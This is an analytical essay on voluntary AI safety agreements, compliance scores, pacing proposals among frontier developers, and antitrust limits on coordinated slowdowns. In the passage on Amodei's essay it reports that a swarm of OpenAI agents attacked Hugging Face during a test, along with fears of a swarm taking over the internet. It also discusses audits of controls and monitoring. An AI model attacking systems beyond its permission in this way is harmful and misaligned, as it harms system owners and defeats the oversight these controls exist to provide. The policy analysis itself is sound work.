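The table compares six agreements that AI companies have made since 2023. The numbers in brackets show how many signatories were among the 12 developers that Epoch AI estimates had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

| Agreement | Breadth | Specificity | Outside checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, then 15 in September 2023 and 16 in July 2024 (6) | Eight commitments, mostly in general terms | None on whether companies comply | None |
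| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 (9) | A published safety framework with risk thresholds that each company sets | None required | None |
| Chinese industry pledge, December 2024 | 17 (at least 2) | General promises on testing, data security and transparency | An industry alliance | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 26, plus xAI for one of three chapters (5) | Detailed steps on documentation, copyright and safety | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
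| US pre-release testing agreements, May 2026 | 5 (4) | Access to models before release | Government testers | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 (6) | Four layers of controls and audits, without risk thresholds | An auditor that each company hires | None |

### The White House commitments and Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what the companies promised:

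- to test models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts taking part
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect the weights of unreleased models
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated audio and images
- to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- to do research on risks to society
- to use AI on problems such as climate change

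None of the eight commitments is a promise to slow development or delay a release. The companies said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

The White House changed which models the commitments covered when the second group joined. In July they covered models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. A company such as Salesforce might never have built a model that powerful, and the promises would then have required nothing of it. From September they covered any model more powerful than the best one the company had produced. The wording therefore became more demanding for companies behind the frontier as membership grew. But some of the promises made little sense for the newcomers, several of which did little model development and had few weights to protect.

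The companies that signed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating how much risk from a model they would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model. The White House commitments contain no such promise, yet the Seoul signatories were a more varied group. The first 16 included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

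The Seoul commitments could attract so many companies because each would set its own threshold. A cautious developer could choose a lower threshold than a bold one and still keep the same promise. How much the commitments restrain developers therefore depends on 20 separate company documents, and a company that never publishes one faces no penalty.

### The Chinese pledge and the European code

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data and be open about what the models could do. These promises resemble those American companies had made to the White House, but the Chinese companies made them to a domestic body, so they don't connect the two groups. Of the companies named here, only Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments.

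The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign and follow it a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign still have those duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's power to impose them on developers of general-purpose models dates from August 2026.

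About 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others were small European firms. The chapter on safety and security, by far the strictest, covers only models that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, so it did not apply to most signatories. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and argued that the rest of the code would harm innovation.

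Refusals can be a sign of an agreement's depth, since a company has little reason to refuse a promise that requires nothing of it. Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and later the Accord, none of which carries a penalty, but refused to sign the code, the only agreement in the table that does. However, Kaplan objected to the code's content, and Meta could have been sincere. Refusing also could not spare Meta the penalties, because the Act applies to it either way.

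### Testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's testing centre examine their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with it, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's AI plan. According to Tom's Hardware, the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Its work had changed little since the Biden administration set it up, and it mainly tested models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

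The number of participating developers therefore rose from two to five without an obvious loss of content in the agreements. But the day before the centre announced them, reporters wrote that the administration was considering making pre-release review compulsory. Companies may have joined partly to show that compulsion was unnecessary.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept the review voluntary. A draft that Politico published in May would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30. According to Craig McDonogh, a consulting firm founder cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump delayed the stricter version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

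The shorter window is a clear loss of depth, but a growing number of developers does not explain it. The draft and the signed order came within weeks of each other, and what changed in between was the government's willingness to override objections.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to ensure they do not hack into other systems. It also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it again, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

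The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

An external auditor is a stronger check than any in the 2023 commitments. But the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Each company chooses its own auditor, who assesses whether its controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The Accord also sets no threshold above which a company must hold back a model and, as Gan notes, no penalty. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves",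 and law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also describes a light approach that relies on companies to police themselves.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). If so, one of the companies bound by the rules chose them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A general dislike of safety pledges can't explain why they didn't sign, because both companies had signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European code. Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia, which signed the Accord, do not.

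CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the same six companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. By the end of the year, each was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards and would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The Accord became more specific in its first two months but gained no members. The dates are easy to check, but they concern whether a company has a team, an auditor and a committee, and each company was left to decide what its minimum standards would contain.

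### Whether depth fell as breadth rose

The six agreements do not get weaker as more companies sign. The European code has the most signatories, the most detailed requirements and the only fines, while the Accord has six signatories and only one page of text. The White House commitments covered more of each newcomer's models after the second round, and the government's testing centre kept doing the same work when three developers joined.

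There may still be a trade-off between how many companies sign an agreement and how strict it is, because the six agreements differ in more than size. A legislature had already imposed the duties behind the European code, so companies' consent mattered less. Companies could have stayed out of the other five agreements if the terms had been strict. The largest of these five groups made the strongest promise of restraint, in Seoul, but it could do so because each company kept control of its own threshold.

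The number of signatories is also a poor measure of breadth. Only five of the European code's 27 signatories, counting xAI, were among Epoch AI's 12, compared with all six of the Accord's. Many companies with little to give up can join an agreement without making it harder to negotiate. A clear example of the trade-off would be an agreement that loosened its terms to win over a developer near the frontier. The cut from 90 days to 30 comes closest, but the government made it for the whole industry at once.

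### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues tested whether 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts and whether it limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. For each company and item, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors.

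The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, none had met every item.

These scores measure what a company has shown in public. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. It does mean that outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its commitments, which matters if developers are in an assurance game.

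The results for individual items fit the argument by Downs and colleagues. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any company selling a model would do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information about their models with the government, and only those two had tested for all the risks the commitments mention. At least ten companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study gives the average score on that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no credit in the text and full credit in the tables.

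Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but several of them made no models that produce either. When recalculated from the study's item scores without the four items on marking, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Average without the items on marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | 64% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | 37% |
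| July 2024 | Apple | 13% | 15% |
| All | 16 | 53% | 47% |

Vague promises also let companies judge themselves generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

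### Why the first signatories scored higher

Later signatories clearly scored lower, possibly because they had less time to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues doubt this explanation because both 2023 groups had at least 15 months. They suggest that the first group's practices already suited the commitments better.

Inflection's score supports their explanation over one based on signing date. Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 37%, below the second group's average, after losing most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The rest of the first group, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

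The comparison between Forum members and non-members is slightly circular, because companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Leaving that item out only reduces the gap from 34 points to 32.

Company size does not explain the scores either. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last and Nvidia scored 50%, while Anthropic, which was far smaller than either, came second. The six high scorers are mostly companies whose main AI work is the kind the commitments describe. They were also among the seven that the White House approached first and could agree to a text that suited them, while the later companies signed one that was largely finished.

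The newcomers' low scores pulled down the average, but they do not show that any earlier signatory became less careful after the others joined, because Wang and colleagues scored every company at the same point in time. This complicates the claim that adding members weakens an agreement.

One remedy is to give companies different duties. When the White House collected commitments in 2024 to fight sexual images made without consent, Meta and Microsoft each made promises that matched the services they run. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach for AI safety, along with precise wording and regular public reports. The least willing company would then have less influence on what the others promise, since one developer could make a strict commitment without every other signatory accepting it.

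### Published safety frameworks and expert grades

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul and in 2025 counted 12 companies that had published one. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that joined later. That is 63% of the first group and 50% of the second, but the difference is not significant because the second group has only four companies.

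Six of the original signatories were missing from METR's count: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Samsung and IBM are large, old companies, so a lack of money does not explain all six absences. The absences of Mistral and Zhipu matter most, since both had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP. METR's review describes what the published frameworks have in common, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for stopping development. It does not grade the frameworks or check whether companies follow them, so the count can include companies with weak ones.

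The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of independent experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The experts judge each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or a D−.

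A company's date of entry explains these grades no better than it explains the White House scores. Meta had been training large language models for years and had signed in July 2023, yet its grade was close to that of xAI, which entered in 2023. Zhipu, founded in 2019, is older than Anthropic. Company size doesn't separate the two groups either, because Meta and Alibaba are both very large.

The three best-graded companies are also the three that have held the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Leading companies may take more care because their models are the first to show dangerous abilities, because journalists and officials watch them more closely, or because their founders were worried about AI from the start. Only eight companies were graded, and the grades partly reflect how much each one discloses, so they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

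If followers are usually less careful, each new one lowers the field's average standard even if the leaders don't change. But if one careless developer can cause a disaster, as in Polborn's model, the least careful developer matters more than the average. The followers' low grades would then be a concern only to the extent that the followers come close to the frontier.

### Pledges as a floor for the law

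The federal record in the United States gives little support to one possible defense of broad pledges, which is that they are shallow only at first. On this view, companies agree on a minimum, the minimum becomes normal practice, and lawmakers then make it compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, which turned part of the White House commitments into a duty. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order was again voluntary, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as a continuation of the 2023 approach.

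California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. The Seoul signatories had agreed to cover the same subjects. The legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Unlike the pledges, the act also imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation, requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

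California's act therefore adopted the floor but left out the strongest promise made in Seoul, which was not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep its risks below its threshold. The act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so they must stop only if those frameworks say they must. Its full requirements also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which excludes most of the companies that signed in Seoul.

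An earlier, stricter Californian bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a few months after the Seoul summit. The act that passed a year later mostly required what leading developers were already doing. This suggests that the pledges may also have limited how strict the law became, since lawmakers found it much easier to pass the part that companies had already accepted. It is hard to know whether a stricter law would have passed without pledges to copy.

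Making the minimum standard compulsory still matters for the companies that had ignored it. Any developer that meets the act's thresholds must now publish a framework, so competitors that had already published one no longer carry a burden that others avoid. But the act will last only if the federal government doesn't override it. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to evaluate state AI laws for conflicts with national policy and to challenge them in court.

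## Which rivals an agreement would have to include

Any slowdown will probably leave out some developers, because a law binds only those within its reach and a voluntary agreement binds only those that sign it. A slowdown can still be worthwhile if it includes a minimum coalition, a group just large enough that its members gain from restraint whatever the outsiders do. That group might be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the only developers that have held the lead, or it might have to include all American developers, or Chinese ones as well. Which developers it needs depends mainly on how far behind the outsiders are.

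### How much delay a lead allows

Epoch AI put the best open-weights models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the same figure for Meta's open models. The UK government's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on tasks that test skill at breaking into computer systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped for more time than that, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

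Suppose the leaders would reach some dangerous level of ability in 12 months at full speed, and followers four months behind continue at that speed. The followers would get there in 16 months, so the leaders can delay reaching that level by at most four months before a follower overtakes them. This limit is the same whether the leaders stop or slow down. If they stop, the followers catch up in four months. At half speed this takes eight months and at three-quarters speed 16, but in each case the leaders have given up four months of progress.

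| Who slows down | Closest outsiders | Longest delay before an outsider draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta, xAI and Chinese developers | About 4 months |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | 4 to 7 months |
| American and Chinese developers | Mistral | Unknown |

On these figures, adding every other American developer to an agreement among the three leaders would extend the delay by at most three months. Only a coalition that includes Chinese developers could plausibly delay for a year or two, and Mistral might still shorten that delay, since it was close behind DeepSeek in September.

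These lags are rough estimates. They compare released models, but the leaders also have unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would then push the frontier forward itself.

A few months of safety research could still be worthwhile. In Gan's calibration, each month of research at the usual level lowers the danger from every later stage of development by about 8%. Four months lower it by 29%, seven by 45%, a year by 64% and two years by 87%. These percentages come from illustrative inputs and leave out the risk of running today's models for longer. They also apply only to developers that do the research. A follower that catches up without doing it is no less dangerous, unless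 it uses what the leaders publish.

Gan's formulas also indicate how much the leaders would have to cut capability research to slow the takeoff. If developers halve the share of computing power they spend on building stronger models, the 18-month takeoff lasts only about four months longer, because their total computing power doubles every six months and a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. Extending the takeoff by a year requires cutting the share from 50% to about 8%, and extending it by two years requires cutting it to about 1.6%. Halving the share would therefore use up a four-month lead, and the delay Amodei had in mind would mean giving up most capability research.

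### Followers that copy, or lack chips

So far the calculation has assumed that followers go on at full speed whatever the leaders do. Some of their progress comes from the leaders, though, through distillation and through methods that leaders publish or reveal by example. Let c be the share of followers' progress that depends on copying. When the leaders give up a month of progress, the followers lose c of a month, so the gap shrinks by only 1 − c. A lead of L months then allows a delay of

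L / (1 − c)

| Share of progress from copying | Delay with a 4-month lead | Delay with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| One half | 8 months | 14 months |
| Two thirds | 12 months | 21 months |
| Five sixths | 24 months | 42 months |

If followers owe two thirds of their progress to the leaders, a coalition of three could delay for a year on its own. That share would be surprisingly high for developers that train their own large models and sometimes publish new methods, as DeepSeek has. It is also hard for outsiders to measure, and it probably differs between a firm that trains its model on a rival model's answers and one that buys its own data.

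A shortage of chips works differently, because it slows followers even when the leaders go at full speed. If the same dangerous level is 12 months away for the leaders and they have a four-month lead, followers that progress at two thirds of their present pace would need 24 months to reach it, which gives the leaders a year to spare. For two spare years, followers would have to slow to about 44% of their present pace. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. If so, giving the leaders one year would require limiting followers to about 44% of the research computing power they would otherwise use, and giving them two would require limiting followers to about 20%. If the dangerous level were only six months away, even one year would require a cut to about 31%.

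Amodei relies on both effects. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these measures work, a smaller coalition is enough. If Chinese developers keep pace despite them, the four-to-seven-month limit still applies.

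### The 2026 proposals for pacing

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

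Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling them, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

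Amodei's plan starts with one developer and then widens. Anthropic committed unilaterally to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices while it trains models, much as supervisors work inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. These limits could cover computing power, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Last, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on that order.

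Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But Musk added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, prevents others from distilling it, and lets the developer keep its lead. But it doesn't stop models from helping to build their successors in private, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

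Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the proposal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he thinks developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Meta matters more to a coalition than Cohere does because it is close behind the leaders.

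By the end of November Amodei had moved further towards mandatory rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the plan would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes the reason he gave for regulation in his September essay, that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

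Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of rivals who stay out. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, reasons that would remain even if China agreed to stop.

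Embedded evaluators could make a small coalition easier to sustain by catching violations sooner, since they would see a training run long before rivals saw the model. According to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins". The accord he signed with six companies later that month did not limit the speed of AI development.

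Other governments were more receptive. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. But most of them have no frontier developer to slow down.

After Trump and Xi's summit in September, the White House announced that they had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline in his second essay. Through a hotline, each government can learn about an accident after it happens, which might help prevent a panic. But a hotline doesn't limit either side's training or let either side check what the other is training.

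Chinese state media treated Amodei's plan as a threat. The *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep China out of AI governance. *China Daily* called it a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, Tom's Hardware reports. The complaint has some basis. Chip controls would help American developers slow down safely without China, but they also give China a reason to refuse if the Americans later ask it to join, because it would have to accept a common pace while its developers were behind and short of chips.

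thezvi argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions anyway. The arithmetic supports that for a delay of a few months. For a year or more, it holds only if followers depend heavily on copying, or if the controls hold them back much more than they did up to 2026.

### What antitrust law allows

Even an agreement among only the three leaders to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety motive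 is unlikely to save it if the court decides that limiting output was its only purpose.

The risk depends on what developers promise one another. Felstead describes several forms of cooperation, from joint safety testing to an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Such an agreement is a form of evaluation-based coordination, in which a test result rather than a date triggers the pause.

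| Arrangement | What developers agree on | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, since each decides alone | Low, though matching public statements can bring a lawsuit |
| Shared testing | Methods and warnings, while each keeps its own schedule | Fairly low if they exchange no release plans |
| Evaluation-based coordination | To pause when a model crosses an agreed threshold | Uncertain, since it limits output but has a specific safety purpose |
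| Pausing agreement | To stop or slow together, whatever tests find | High |

Lawyers disagree most about the two agreements to pause. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that a wider, legitimate collaboration reasonably needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and let any delay follow from them.

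Developers could also break the law by agreeing to do too little about safety. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, pointed out that a collective decision not to deploy safety measures could count as fixing quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar arrangement. They had worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common safety standard should therefore leave each developer free to exceed it.

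On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google. They filed in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, making subscriptions worth less, and cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint, in which they argue that the law does not let competitors decide "that competition is too dangerous". They accept that any company may slow down by itself.

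The claim looks difficult to prove from public statements alone. Rivals' praise for an essay does not clearly show that they agreed on anything, and Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow. Still, even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because defending it costs money and gives the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the companies' internal messages.

### Whether developers need a waiver

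Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said he saw no need for a waiver to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talk about safety. These statements conflict less than they seem to, since talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing on a pace. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

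Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson, who had already accused the leaders of trying to lock out competitors, said everyone should be suspicious of a request for both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Biden administration officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

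The companies could ask for guidance instead of an exemption. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and a similar statement could cover jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. It probably wouldn't cover the pace of development or release dates, which are close to what antitrust law protects. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026.

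A small coalition is no safer under antitrust law than a large one. Two competitors are enough for an illegal agreement, and a group that includes all the leaders controls more of the market than a group of followers. AI Central reports that ICLE, a law and economics research centre, suggested a market-share threshold of 25% for research collaborations. A rule that protected only groups below such a threshold would probably exclude the three leaders, whose restraint would matter most. The simplest way to avoid this problem is for the government to limit every developer in the country, but the Trump administration opposes that.

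### Starting with a small core

The case for starting with the three leaders is the same as for the planned Standards Authority. They will probably meet a new danger first, and three companies can settle terms more easily than a dozen. Amodei believes good practice then spreads without an agreement. He has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. thezvi likes the tactic but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models, which encourages others to race too.

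Alberto thinks the core could be even smaller, because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and others will find it hard to catch up. But a pact between those two in September would have left out Google, which briefly took the lead in November.

If only a small core of developers slows down, others can free ride. Meta or Moonshot would benefit from any reduction in danger the core achieved, and could also win its customers. The core could ask the government to bind everyone, but critics would then object, as they do to the Standards Authority, that the leaders are entrenching themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, because a burden that a company accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*,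 some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts about an antitrust waiver.

These objections apply to different arrangements. If outsiders remain free to race, the leaders' advantage shrinks, so the pact doesn't entrench them. If a rule holds everyone to the same rate of progress, nobody can free ride, but the developers that were ahead when it began stay ahead. Amodei presents this as a benefit, since pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", but Cohere, Meta or a Chinese developer would have to agree to stay behind in order to join.

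Capability checkpoints would be easier for followers to accept. Holland & Knight describes a version in which a model that can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems by itself, must pass agreed safety tests before its developer develops it further. Followers could keep catching up until they reached the checkpoint, where every developer would face the same condition. The leaders would lose some of their advantage while they waited, so they would agree only if they cared more about the danger than about staying ahead.

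## Whether restraint has declined as rivals multiplied

Developers have also held back several times since 2019 without any agreement. If more rivals make restraint harder, we would expect developers to have given up more by holding back when there were a handful of them than in 2026, when there were about a dozen.

### Delays among a handful of rivals

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and false news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had trained and published a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

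OpenAI lost little by delaying GPT-2 for nine months, since it wasn't selling the model. The two graduates who made the delay less useful would not appear on any list of frontier developers.

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but let few outsiders use it. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had told employees the company had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from Google's search engine and its advertisements. Some of Google's caution therefore served its own interests and doesn't count as self-restraint.

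Anthropic's delay fits the definition better. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it was wary of speeding up progress in AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that managers rushed it out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, the model Anthropic was holding back helped start the race that Anthropic wanted to avoid. OpenAI could not see that Anthropic had decided to wait, and in an assurance game this ignorance can be enough to make restraint fail.

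Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later. Google employees told Bloomberg that a colleague had asked the company not to launch Bard and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment.

One rival's release of ChatGPT was therefore enough to end both delays. The number of frontier developers hardly changed that winter, and ChatGPT came from a company that was already at the frontier.

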